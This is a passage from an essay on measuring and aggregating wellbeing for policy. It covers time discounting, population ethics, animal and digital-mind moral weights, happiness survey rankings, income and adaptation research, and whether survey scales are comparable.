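Pure time preference also conflicts with a principle most economists accept, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and the choice would affect nobody else. A high enough δ still ranks the later life lower. If the discount also applies to the past, deaths in the Middle Ages count as worse than otherwise identical deaths now.

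The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ because he thought impartiality would require too much sacrifice. He calculated that, under assumptions that seem plausible, a society with δ at zero would have to save more than two thirds of its income. In Ramsey's example, a family with £500 a year would save about £300. Such a sacrifice is especially hard to justify when the people who benefit will be richer than those who make it, but that is a reason to raise ε rather than δ. A higher ε reduces the weight of gains to rich people whenever they live. If future people turn out poorer than we are, a high ε gives their gains more weight, while a high δ still gives them less. Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen offered another reply, that future wellbeing can be just as valuable as ours without our having a duty to maximise the total. On that view, Arrow's argument, like the argument for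 favouring citizens, is about how much a government may ask of people, and is no reason to value future wellbeing less.

Some economists would discount the future because the public does, but the people whose interests are discounted have no vote.

### How many people there should be

A policy can also change how many people there will be. Suppose a government can bring about either a population of 10 people with wellbeing of 8 each or one of 100 different people with wellbeing of 1 each. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the person living it, so a life at 1 is just worth living.

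| Rule | 10 people at 8 | 100 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 80 | 100 |
| Average wellbeing | 8 | 1 |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | 60 | −100 |

The total view favours the larger population and the average view the smaller one. On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some level higher than zero, here set at 2. Each person at 8 then contributes 6 and each person at 1 contributes −1, so this view ranks the smaller population much higher.

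On the total view, enough lives at 1 will always outweigh any number of lives at 8. The view therefore implies what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

The other two views avoid it in this example, but both lead to a result that looks worse. The 10 people at 8 could be joined by either one person at −5, a life of misery, or ten people at 1. Adding the miserable person lowers the average to 6.8, while adding the ten others lowers it to 4.5, so the average view ranks adding the miserable person higher. The critical-level view gives the same ranking, because the miserable life contributes −7 and the ten worthwhile lives contribute −10 in total.

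Another argument leads to the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. Adding 90 people at 1 to the 10 people at 8, without affecting the first 10, does not seem to make things worse. Bringing all 100 to 1.8 then looks like an improvement, because it makes the population equal and raises the total from 170 to 180. So 100 people at 1.8 are better than 10 at 8. The same steps can be repeated by adding 900 people at 0.1 and bringing everyone to 0.28, and then with ever larger populations at ever lower levels. To reject the argument, one must deny that adding worthwhile lives is harmless, that equality with a larger total is better, or that "better than" carries over from one step to the next.

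Parfit published an argument of this kind in 1984, and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius later proved theorems about the difficulty. His theorem of 2000 shows that any ranking of populations by wellbeing that meets three reasonable-looking conditions must have at least one of three unwelcome implications. It may imply the Repugnant Conclusion, put adding miserable lives above adding worthwhile ones (as the average and critical-level views above do), or put an unequal population above an equal one of the same size with more total wellbeing. Anyone who wants a complete ranking therefore has to give up one of the conditions or accept one of the implications.

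Many specialists have concluded that the Repugnant Conclusion might be acceptable. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), 29 researchers jointly state that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They neither endorse the conclusion nor agree on why it should be tolerated. Some distrust intuitions about huge numbers, or suspect that people who picture a life barely worth living are really picturing a bad one. Others point out that no government will ever face a choice like Parfit's. Still others argue that rival views have the same fault. The average view does, for example, if a million past people who lived at zero wellbeing also count. Adding 100 people at level 1 then raises the average more than adding 10 at level 8, so the average view favours the larger group. Zuber and colleagues report that Parfit himself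 later called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible.

One could also refuse to treat new lives as a benefit. Jan Narveson's slogan was that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". But on a strict version of this view, we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, since none of them exists yet. Milder versions give existing people extra weight, or hold that we have a reason to avoid creating miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones.

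### Hens and insects

The individuals in the formula W(u₁, u₂, ..., uₙ) need not be human. Suppose that under Growth, D and E get richer by setting up an egg farm with 1,000 caged hens, and gain 2 points of wellbeing between them. Each hen has a bad life, at −2 on a hen's own scale, so the hens' total is −2,000. To combine the figures, the government needs a moral weight, which is the number of human points that one hen point is worth. Growth still raises the sum if the weight is below 0.001, but above that the hens' misery outweighs D and E's gain.

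Nobody knows the weight that precisely. It depends on whether a hen feels anything, on how intensely it feels compared with a person, and perhaps on its moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that the same suffering matters more in a being with greater psychological capacities. Researchers can count a hen's neurons or test how hard it will work to avoid pain, but neither result establishes how much its wellbeing should count relative to a person's.

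By a common rough estimate, there are more than a billion insects for every person, so even if each insect counted one billionth as much as a person, insects together would count about as much as all of humanity. A sum that includes them could therefore depend almost entirely on a guess about how much an insect should count.

This is a good reason to be wary of such a sum, but a poor reason to set animals' weight at zero. Zero is also a guess, and it is certainly wrong if hens can suffer. A government could instead protect animals with a limit, such as a ban on cages, which doesn't require an exchange rate between human and animal welfare. But a limit doesn't show how much human benefit would justify an exception.

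### Utility monsters and digital minds

Some beings could dominate a sum even if they were few. Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain far more wellbeing from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. If E were a utility monster and got a hundred times as much wellbeing from each extra thousand as A does, utilitarians would have to give E everything A owns. Nozick took this as an objection to utilitarianism. Parfit replied that we can hardly imagine a life millions of times as good as ours, but can easily imagine a population millions of times as large, which has the same effect on the sum.

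Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, meaning machine minds with experiences, desires and interests of their own, could be "super-beneficiaries", beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. A digital mind might need few resources to run, be easy to copy, and live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also feel pleasures more intense than any of ours. In human evolution, a few seconds in a fire could deprive someone of every child they might have had, while no single meal could add nearly as many, so pain may have evolved to be stronger than pleasure. Someone designing a digital mind would not have to keep that imbalance. If wellbeing consists of having one's desires satisfied, the task is easier still, since a designer could create a mind whose strongest desire is already satisfied, such as the desire that at least fourteen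 stars exist.

These routes do not all produce Nozick's monster. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that easy copying leads to many beings who together outweigh humans, not to a single being who does. The difference matters to anyone who would give way to a billion others but not to one, although someone who only adds up wellbeing has no reason to care about it.

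Forecasters expect digital minds to matter at first more through their numbers than through each one's capacity for wellbeing. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about such minds, defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 20 per cent chance that they would exist by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance by 2050. Assuming that the first one arrived by 2040, the median expert thought that within five years digital minds could together have as much capacity for wellbeing as a billion humans. Most doubted that minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much within ten years. The experts disagreed about whether digital minds' lives would be good or bad on balance, so it is unclear whether they would raise or lower total wellbeing. Caviola and Saad caution that they probably recruited too many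 people who already took the subject seriously.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, suggests that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The estimate covers systems with enough outward traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn, whether or not they are conscious. It is therefore an estimate of candidates for inclusion, and possibly none of them feels anything. They are also hard to count, because one model on one cluster of chips might run the conversations of a hundred virtual friends, which could be one individual or a hundred. Shiller counts each friend separately. Individual animals are easier to count, though we may not know how much weight to give them.

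The argument for counting digital minds is that if two beings function alike and have the same conscious experience, it is hard to see why the one made of silicon should matter less. One argument against counting them now is that nobody can yet tell which systems, if any, have experiences. Another is that digital minds are easy to copy, so a company could change the national total by renting more computers. If every copy could claim an equal basic income, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom accept that societies might have to restrict copying, and note that we would probably restrict human births too if people could have a baby every few minutes.

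They also propose a compromise, such as giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything, and humans could also do very well if digital minds had made the world many orders of magnitude richer than it is now. The arrangement would be hard to sustain, because humans would depend on a far larger and more capable population to keep giving them their share.

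## Asking people how their lives are going

A government can ask people how they are doing, but it cannot ask hens or people not yet born. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (Lomas, Koga and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of question distinguished by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Life evaluations, such as the 8 out of 10 that A and E each gave, rate life as a whole. Questions about feelings ask, for example, whether someone felt worry or enjoyment for much of the previous day. Questions about meaning and purpose ask whether people think what they do is worthwhile.

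A person such as the anxious E can score very differently on the three, and so can a country. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) find in *International evidence on happiness and social media* that, with other factors held constant, GDP per person predicts a country's life evaluations but not how often its people laugh or enjoy themselves. Six of the ten countries with the most frequent positive emotions are in Latin America.

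### From a thousand answers to a ranking

That study is a chapter of the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries every year by a life evaluation called the Cantril ladder, after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which step they are on now. Each person decides what the best life would be, so A might think of a healthy back and E of a good night's sleep.

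Gallup weights each country's 1,000 or so yearly answers so that the sample resembles the population. The World Happiness Report combines three years of answers to reduce random error. If the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) is 2 points, the average of a simple random sample of 1,000 is usually within 0.12 points of the true average, and that of a sample of 3,000 within 0.07. But combining years means that a war or an economic collapse takes up to three years to show its full effect in the average.

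The ranking uses only the ladder answers. Many readers take it for an index of six factors because the published chart splits each country's bar into coloured pieces for GDP per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity and perceived corruption. Helliwell and colleagues work out afterwards how well these factors explain the answers. If a country's GDP doubled and its people gave the same answers as before, its score would not change. The factors explain more than three quarters of the variation across countries and years, but Latin American countries score about half a point higher than predicted.

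By these estimates, a country with twice the GDP per person of an otherwise similar one scores about 0.2 points higher. A country where 90 per cent of people have someone to count on scores about 0.28 points higher than a similar one where 80 per cent do. Neither figure shows what a policy would achieve, since happier people may also find it easier to make friends and earn money.

In the 2026 edition, which covers 2023 to 2025, Finland came first for the ninth year in a row, with a score of 7.764. Costa Rica came fourth with 7.439, up from 23rd in 2023, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026 complex global picture of social media and happiness* (2026). Afghanistan came last of 147 countries with 1.446, and Afghan women averaged 1.26.

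Ranks near the middle mean much less than these, because the 107 countries between the top and bottom twenty span only 2.4 points. Even the United States, in 23rd place, could plausibly rank anywhere from 12th to 30th, and Belize, in 27th, anywhere from 10th to 48th.

A good national average can also hide a group that is doing badly. In 85 of 136 countries, people under 25 are happier than they were in 2006–2010. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, life evaluations among under-25s have fallen by an average of 0.86 points, though all four countries still rank in the top 25 overall. Social media may be part of the reason, but about 90 per cent of young Latin Americans use it too, and their life evaluations have risen.

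### The Global Flourishing Study

The Global Flourishing Study asks about more parts of life and gets a very different order. Its first wave, mainly from 2023, surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries (counting Hong Kong). VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report on that wave in *The Global Flourishing Study*, and Zambelli and colleagues analysed the same answers. The study's researchers plan to question the same people every year for five years.

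Their index is the average of twelve answers from 0 to 10, two for each of six areas:

- happiness: satisfaction with life, and how happy the person usually feels
- health: physical and mental
- meaning: whether what the person does is worthwhile, and whether they understand their purpose
- character: promoting good even in difficult situations, and giving up happiness now for more later
- relationships: contentment with them, and whether they are as satisfying as the person would like
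- finances: how rarely the person worries about living expenses, or about safety, food and housing

Indonesia has the highest average and Japan the lowest. Sweden is 13th, or 18th if the index leaves out finances. Among the same 22 countries, the 2026 World Happiness Report puts Sweden first and Indonesia 14th. The table compares four countries, and all its columns except the first come from the Global Flourishing Study.

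| | Ladder, World Happiness Report 2026 | Ladder | Life satisfaction | Usual happiness | Twelve-question index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.26 | 7.20 | 7.09 | 7.03 | 7.10 |
| Indonesia | 5.62 | 6.97 | 7.99 | 8.04 | 8.10 |
| Japan | 6.13 | 5.90 | 6.03 | 6.22 | 5.89 |
| Tanzania | 3.90 | 4.40 | 5.33 | 6.58 | 7.19 |

The choice of question explains part of the disagreement. Indonesians rate their satisfaction a full point higher than their place on the ladder, while Swedes rate it slightly lower. But Indonesia's average on the ladder is also 1.35 points higher in the Global Flourishing Study than in the World Happiness Report. More than half of the 2.48-point gap between Indonesia's first and last scores in the table is therefore a difference between two surveys' results on the same question.

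Lomas and colleagues suggest several reasons why two surveys can get different answers to the same question. The surveys may have taken place in different months, or one may have used the web and the other the telephone. People willing to join a five-year study may also be more content than those who answer a single poll. The gap between surveys varies by place. Germany's ladder average was almost the same in the first wave as in the 2024 World Happiness Report (6.74 and 6.72), but Hong Kong's was 6.85 in the first wave and 5.32 in the report.

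The contrast between Sweden and Indonesia probably holds beyond one sample. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing*, which covers 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019, also finds that Scandinavian countries do better on the ladder than on a broad score for flourishing, while Indonesia does better on the broad score. Still, VanderWeele and colleagues warn against treating their own list as a ranking, because translation and habits of using the scale differ between countries. A habit of choosing middling numbers does not fully explain Japan's low scores, since yes-or-no questions show the same pattern.

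All the country averages above come from the first wave. *Cohort update* reports that the second wave is complete and that the researchers have added mainland China. Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public* (2026) announced free access to both waves in April. By late May the core team had published 85 papers, mostly on the first wave, and was still writing up the second and third, according to the Human Flourishing Program's *The Global Flourishing Study Is Now a Global Resource*.

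In the first wave, average flourishing was about 7.0 in every age group under 50 and rose to 7.36 among people over 80. Only repeated interviews with the same people, as in the later waves, can show whether today's young adults will become happier as they age or stay less happy than earlier generations.

### What the ladder brings to mind

Across the 22 countries, average ladder scores have a correlation of 0.58 with GDP per person. For life satisfaction the correlation is only 0.05, though with so few countries it could plausibly be anywhere from −0.38 to 0.46. One possible explanation is that the image of a ladder makes people think about status.

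Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024), in *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, tested this on 1,581 British adults. They randomly gave each person one of five versions of the question and asked what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original wording, 17.3 per cent of the words people used came from standard lists of words about power and money. Removing the ladder reduced this share to 11.3 per cent, and also removing the words "bottom" and "top" reduced it to 7 per cent. When the top stood for the most harmonious life instead of the best possible one, the share was about 5 per cent.

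The participants also said which level they would like to be at. Fewer than a third of those given the ladder chose 10, although 10 stood for the best possible life for them. If the top rung suggests being rich and powerful, some people may not want to reach it, and a government that tries to move everyone up would be pursuing something they don't want. Even with the ladder, though, more than four fifths of the words describing the top of the scale had nothing to do with power or money, and people may think about other things when they place themselves on it.

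Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, compared how strongly the ladder and life satisfaction correlate with the other eleven questions in the flourishing index. Satisfaction had the higher average correlation in all 22 countries. In 14 of them it also correlated more strongly with the two questions about finances, where they had expected the ladder to do so. They conclude that satisfaction should replace the ladder as the main single question if the result holds more widely.

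That conclusion assumes the flourishing index is the right thing to track. The satisfaction question may also have had an advantage because it came straight after the question about happiness, one of the eleven, and people may answer neighbouring questions similarly. Lomas and colleagues recommend satisfaction for new surveys, but would let the World Happiness Report keep the ladder so that its scores stay comparable over time.

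### Income and happiness

In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin compared surveys from 19 countries and found that richer people were happier than poorer people in the same country. In the United States in 1970, people in the highest income group were almost twice as likely as those in the lowest to call themselves very happy. Yet average happiness there had shown no lasting rise since 1946, although incomes had grown a great deal. This contrast is known as the Easterlin paradox. Easterlin argued that people judge their income against other people's, so a rise that everyone shares leaves them feeling no better off.

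Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) disputed the paradox in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*. With data from many more countries, they found that average satisfaction rises with GDP per person, and found no income level at which it stops rising. In Japan, which had been a leading example of growth without rising happiness, the survey questions had changed over the years, and satisfaction had risen during periods when the wording stayed the same. They accepted that the United States had grown richer without growing happier. Easterlin and colleagues replied in *The happiness–income paradox revisited* (2010) that happiness rises in booms and falls in slumps, but that over ten years or more, it does not increase more in countries that grow faster.

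The 2026 World Happiness Report contains evidence for both sides. China and Viet Nam, whose economies have grown quickly, are among the countries with large gains in happiness since 2006–2010. But happiness has fallen significantly in fifteen Western industrial countries and risen significantly in only four, although most of these countries have become richer.

Researchers also disagree about whether more money eventually stops helping individuals. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers from a daily Gallup survey of Americans. Ladder scores kept rising with income, by about the same amount for each doubling. Feelings, which the survey measured with yes-or-no questions about the previous day, stopped improving at incomes of about $75,000 a year.

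Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used a smartphone app to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Across more than 1.7 million reports, feelings improved about as much with each doubling of income above $80,000 as below it.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023). They suspected that the yes-or-no questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, because both say yes to having enjoyed themselves. That would mean the earlier plateau described only unhappiness. Killingsworth's data supported this. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, feelings improved up to about $100,000 and then levelled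 off. Among the happiest 30 per cent, they improved faster above that point. The differences in feelings were modest, however, typically about 5 points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and those on $250,000.

These results put Growth and Transfer much closer together than mean income does. If each doubling of income adds half a point to anyone's life evaluation, Growth and Transfer each raise the average of the five by 0.08 points. If the government measures feelings instead, and E is one of the unhappy people for whom the benefit stops at 100 thousand, Growth raises the average by only 0.03. But both calculations assume that the money itself makes people happier, which a comparison of richer and poorer people cannot establish.

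### Getting used to gains and losses

Hedonic adaptation is the return towards a person's usual level of happiness after something good or bad happens. The classic study is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), in which Philip Brickman and colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 others for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 and the comparison group at 3.82, a difference small enough to be chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96, clearly lower than the others, although people often cite the study as proof that we get used to anything. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so the study could not show whether anyone had returned to an earlier level of happiness.

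Surveys that follow people over time show that how fully they adapt depends on the event. Richard Lucas (2007), in *Long-term disability is associated with lasting changes in subjective well-being*, used surveys that followed Germans and Britons for years before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008), in *Does happiness adapt?*, estimated a larger recovery from British data, at 30 to 50 per cent of the loss.

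Losing a job also has lasting effects. In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. On average, those who lost their jobs did not fully return to their earlier satisfaction, even after finding new work.

Lotteries provide a better test of whether money makes people happier, because chance decides who wins. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after their draws. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than similar players who had won less, but the effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. So a windfall may appear to bring a lasting benefit or hardly any, depending on whether researchers ask about life satisfaction or about happiness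 and mental health.

### The spread behind an average

Wellbeing varies much more within countries than between them. In the Global Flourishing Study, differences between national averages account for about 10 per cent of the variation in ladder scores and 6 per cent in happiness. India and Japan have similar average ladder scores, 5.63 and 5.90, but their standard deviations are 3.58 and 2.15, so a much larger share of Indians must place themselves near the top or the bottom. Extreme misery is therefore probably much more common in India, even though a ranking by averages puts the two countries close together.

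VanderWeele and colleagues find that flourishing tends to be most unequal in the countries where its average is lowest, as measured by the Gini coefficient. This is partly because the Gini coefficient divides the gaps between people by the average, so the same gaps produce a higher figure in a country with a lower average.

An average also rises by the same amount whether someone moves from 2 to 3 or from 8 to 9. Helliwell and colleagues prefer to think about how full lives are rather than how empty, because this directs attention to improving everyone's life instead of waiting to repair damage. Lomas and colleagues, who include Helliwell, suggest that helping people with the lowest scores may be more effective and "more morally worthy".

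## Checking that scores can be compared between people

A and E both rated their lives at 8, and a national average counts their answers as equal. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins denied that anyone could know whether two people's satisfactions are equal. We can observe what A and E choose, and each can examine their own feelings, but neither method lets us compare the strength of A's feelings with E's. Robbins told of an Indian official who explained Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin and was willing to treat people as equally capable of happiness, but he considered this an ethical assumption because no observation could prove the Brahmin wrong.

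The economist John Harsanyi replied that we make such comparisons by imagining ourselves in another person's place, with that person's tastes and upbringing. The guess may be wrong, but it rests on evidence. If two people have similar histories and react similarly to the same loss, it is arbitrary to suppose that one suffers ten times as much. The method works less well for people as different as A and E, because nobody knows exactly which differences in temperament or upbringing change the strength of a feeling.

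Sen answered that a comparison can be useful without being exact. We can be confident that the burning of Rome harmed the other Romans more than it benefited Nero, even if we cannot say how much more. Suppose again that Transfer raises A by 3 points and lowers E by 2. The total then rises if one of E's points is worth less than 1.5 of A's, so a government that is sure of this can rank the two states.

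Averaging survey answers assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, that everyone uses the same scale, and that the scale keeps its meaning over time. Plant (2020), in *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, gives a reason to expect these assumptions to be roughly true. People who answer a vague question want to be understood, so they try to read the scale as they think others will. The obvious reading is that 0 and 10 are the lowest and highest levels that occur in practice, with equal steps between them. Researchers can test whether people read it that way.

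### Equal steps

Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, while in another group half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first group has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if true wellbeing is proportional to the square of the answer, the averages to compare are 36 and 36.5, and the second group is ahead. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order but widens the gaps between higher ones. The ranking therefore depends on whether the difference in wellbeing between 6 and 8 is greater than the difference between 3 and 6.

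Some rankings avoid this problem. If the first group has at least as large a share of people at or above every score as the second, no change in the spacing between scores can rank it lower. The example fails that test because everyone in the first group reaches 6 but nobody reaches 8. Comparing medians also avoids the problem, since the middle person stays in the middle whatever the spacing, but a median does not show how badly off the people at the bottom are.

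Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, argue that almost no comparison of average happiness is reliable. Many surveys offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who give the same answer may not be equally happy. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the resulting ranking of the groups can be reversed unless the two curves have exactly the same spread.

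To see why, write x for happiness on the researcher's scale, with average μ and standard deviation σ. If true happiness is e^(cx) for some positive number c, its average is

e^(cμ + c²σ²/2)

If each step up the scale is larger than the one before, a wider spread of scores raises a group's average, and the effect is stronger the faster the steps grow. Suppose one group has an average score of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2. If each step is about one and a half times as large as the one before, the second group has the higher average on the new scale. If the first group had the wider spread instead, steps that shrank at the same rate would give it the lower average.

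Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known findings, including comparisons between countries and the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None holds without some assumption about how happiness is distributed.

Even if a ranking could be reversed, the reversal may be unlikely. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, concluded that people treat scales with more than three answers as roughly evenly spaced. Researchers lacked a measure of how uneven the steps must be to overturn a result, and of how uneven they are in practice.

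### How uneven the steps are

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, supply both. They define a cost, C, for any spacing of the answers:

C = (standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring answers) ÷ (the largest standard deviation possible)

C is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Squaring the answers on a scale from 0 to 10 gives gaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, and a C of 0.19. The ranking of the two groups above would reverse at a much lower C, just under 0.05.

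To find out which costs are realistic, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 British and American adults how satisfied they were with their lives. The participants then moved sliders along a line until the distances between the numbers matched what they had meant by them. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. The average cost was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers allowed for careless answers. About 36 per cent of those who passed the checks said they wanted equal steps, and very few had a cost above 0.5.

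People may not know how they use a scale, so the researchers also tried indirect methods. In one, participants rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units. Height ratings implied a cost of about 0.14, and weight ratings implied 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. It would be surprising if such different methods agreed this closely by chance, although nobody can check satisfaction ratings against an objective measurement.

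Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on wellbeing from leading economics journals, with 28,522 estimates of how wellbeing varies with other factors. If any spacing that preserves the order is allowed, about 60 per cent of the estimates can change sign, so that something associated with higher wellbeing becomes associated with lower wellbeing. If the spacing can be no more uneven than people's average, about 25 per cent can change sign. Most of these estimates are for background variables, such as age or sex, that the papers did not print. Almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level changed sign under a plausible spacing.

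Results that only just reach significance are much less robust. About 85 per cent of the main findings with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 lose significance under some plausible spacing.

The sizes of effects are also unreliable, and policy often depends on them. Nine of the papers estimate the effects of both unemployment and income. On average, the ratio of the unemployment effect to the income effect can be anywhere from −2 to −5 under plausible spacings, and from −1 to −10 under any spacing that preserves the order. Because these ratios use the logarithm of income, the range is far wider in money. A ratio of −2 implies that compensating someone for unemployment would take extra income of about six times their current income, and −5 implies nearly 150 times.

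A single large survey gives a narrower range. In data from 1.2 million Americans, if the steps on the scale are equal, someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. If the steps can be unequal, at a cost of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A government could safely conclude that unemployment is very bad for people, but it should be wary of a programme that passes a cost-benefit test only if the figure is $226,000.

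Economists who distrust happiness data for this reason should be equally wary of some measures they already accept. In the five leading economics journals, 41 per cent of the wellbeing estimates can change sign if the answers are spaced differently on the scale, compared with 56 per cent of the estimates for attitudes to risk and 58 per cent for trust.

### The same scale for everyone

Even if the steps on each person's scale are equal, a one-point rise may represent more wellbeing for E than for A. Growth and Transfer raised average life evaluation by the same amount when doubling anyone's income added half a point. Growth produces more wellbeing if each of E's points represents 10 per cent more wellbeing than other people's, while Transfer produces more if each represents 10 per cent less.

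Differences in how people use the scale cancel out in a large sample if they are random, as is often argued. Plant points out that differences between cultures may not be random, so they can remain in a national average however many people answer. Comparing gains requires only that a point is the same size for everyone, but saying that one country is happier than another also requires that a 7 means the same level of happiness in both.

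Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that some people use only a few of the numbers on a life satisfaction scale, and that education predicts who does so. This helps explain why education had seemed to do little for life satisfaction, or even to lower it, after controlling for income.

*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) uses calibration questions, which ask everyone to rate the same thing, to measure differences in how people use rating scales. In one, people see a grey circle and rate how dark it is from 0 to 100. If A says 60 and E says 75, the difference must come from how they use the numbers (or from their eyesight or screens), because the circle is the same. Other questions ask people to rate how curvy lines are, or to rate a described situation, such as having a poor memory, as if it were their own.

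The method describes each person with two numbers. The shifter, α, is how far the person's answers lie above or below other people's, and the stretcher, β, is how widely they spread out. Leaving out random error, the answer is

answer = 60 + α + β × (common score − 60)

A person's common score is the average answer people would give if they were all in that person's situation. In the sample, differences in scale use stretch or compress answers around a score of roughly 60. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95 per cent of people have a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6. Two people with a common score of 80, shifters of zero and stretchers at either end of this range could therefore answer 68 and 92.

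Correcting for this requires four assumptions:

- One person's use of the scale converts into another's by a shift and a stretch.
- Everyone perceives the thing in a calibration question in the same way.
- People use the scale for wellbeing as they do, on average, for the calibration questions.
- Errors in the answers are random and unrelated to one another or to wellbeing.

The evidence for the first assumption is fairly good, since the average answers of different groups lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other. The second is safer for circles than for described situations because, as Angus Deaton has objected, people may be unable to imagine a life unlike their own, or may fill in missing details from their own lives. The third is safer for described situations, because rating a circle is so unlike rating a life. People who gave higher ratings to the circles also tended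 to rate their own wellbeing higher, but the correlation was only 0.12. It was 0.39 for the described situations, though some of that correlation may arise because people rating them were partly describing themselves.

Benjamin and colleagues applied the method to 3,358 American online workers. The correction barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several results for anxiety. It also made people's ratings of their own height match their actual height more closely, which suggests that it removes some distortion.

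Inequality of wellbeing changed much more, with the variance falling by more than half after correcting for scale use and random error. The wide spread of ladder answers in India, which looked like a sign of extreme misery, might therefore partly reflect a habit of choosing numbers near the ends of the scale. Nobody has shown that it does, and Kaiser (2026), in slides commenting on the method, asks whether results from an American online sample hold in other cultures.

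Calibration can show that A and E use numbers differently, but it does not answer Robbins's objection. If the Brahmin rated every circle exactly as his neighbour did, he could still insist that his own feelings were ten times as strong, so Harsanyi's argument is still necessary.

### The same scale over time

In 1959 Americans placed themselves at 6.58 on the ladder on average. In 1964 interviewers asked a new sample where they had stood five years earlier, and the average answer was 5.92. Prati and Senik (2026) suggest in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* that the scale had shifted between the two surveys. If the best possible life, which defines the top of the ladder, improves, people may need to be more satisfied to give the same answer.

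Bad memory explains some of the gap. To estimate how much, Prati and Senik interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming the scale would hardly move in that time. People remembered their earlier score as 0.12 points lower than it had been. Subtracting 0.12 from the gap of 0.66 leaves 0.54. If the whole scale moved up by that much, the average of 6.81 reported in 1964 would be about 7.35 on the 1959 scale.

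Prati and Senik repeated this in five-year steps up to 2008. If the whole scale shifted, American satisfaction roughly doubled. If the bottom stayed fixed and only the top rose, satisfaction reached 17.2 on the 1959 scale extended past 10, about two and a half times its starting level. Under either assumption, the Easterlin paradox disappears for the United States.

The correction can also lower estimates of satisfaction. Ukrainians' average reported life satisfaction was about the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected average fell. Rescaling might also explain part of the apparent recovery in life satisfaction among people who become disabled, if they come to judge their lives by a lower standard.

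Easterlin thinks people really are no more satisfied than before. They remember having less money and judge by today's standards that they must have been less happy. Prati and Senik accept that their data cannot separate this explanation from a change in how people use the scale. Their series therefore estimates how satisfaction changed if the scale moved, but does not prove that it moved.

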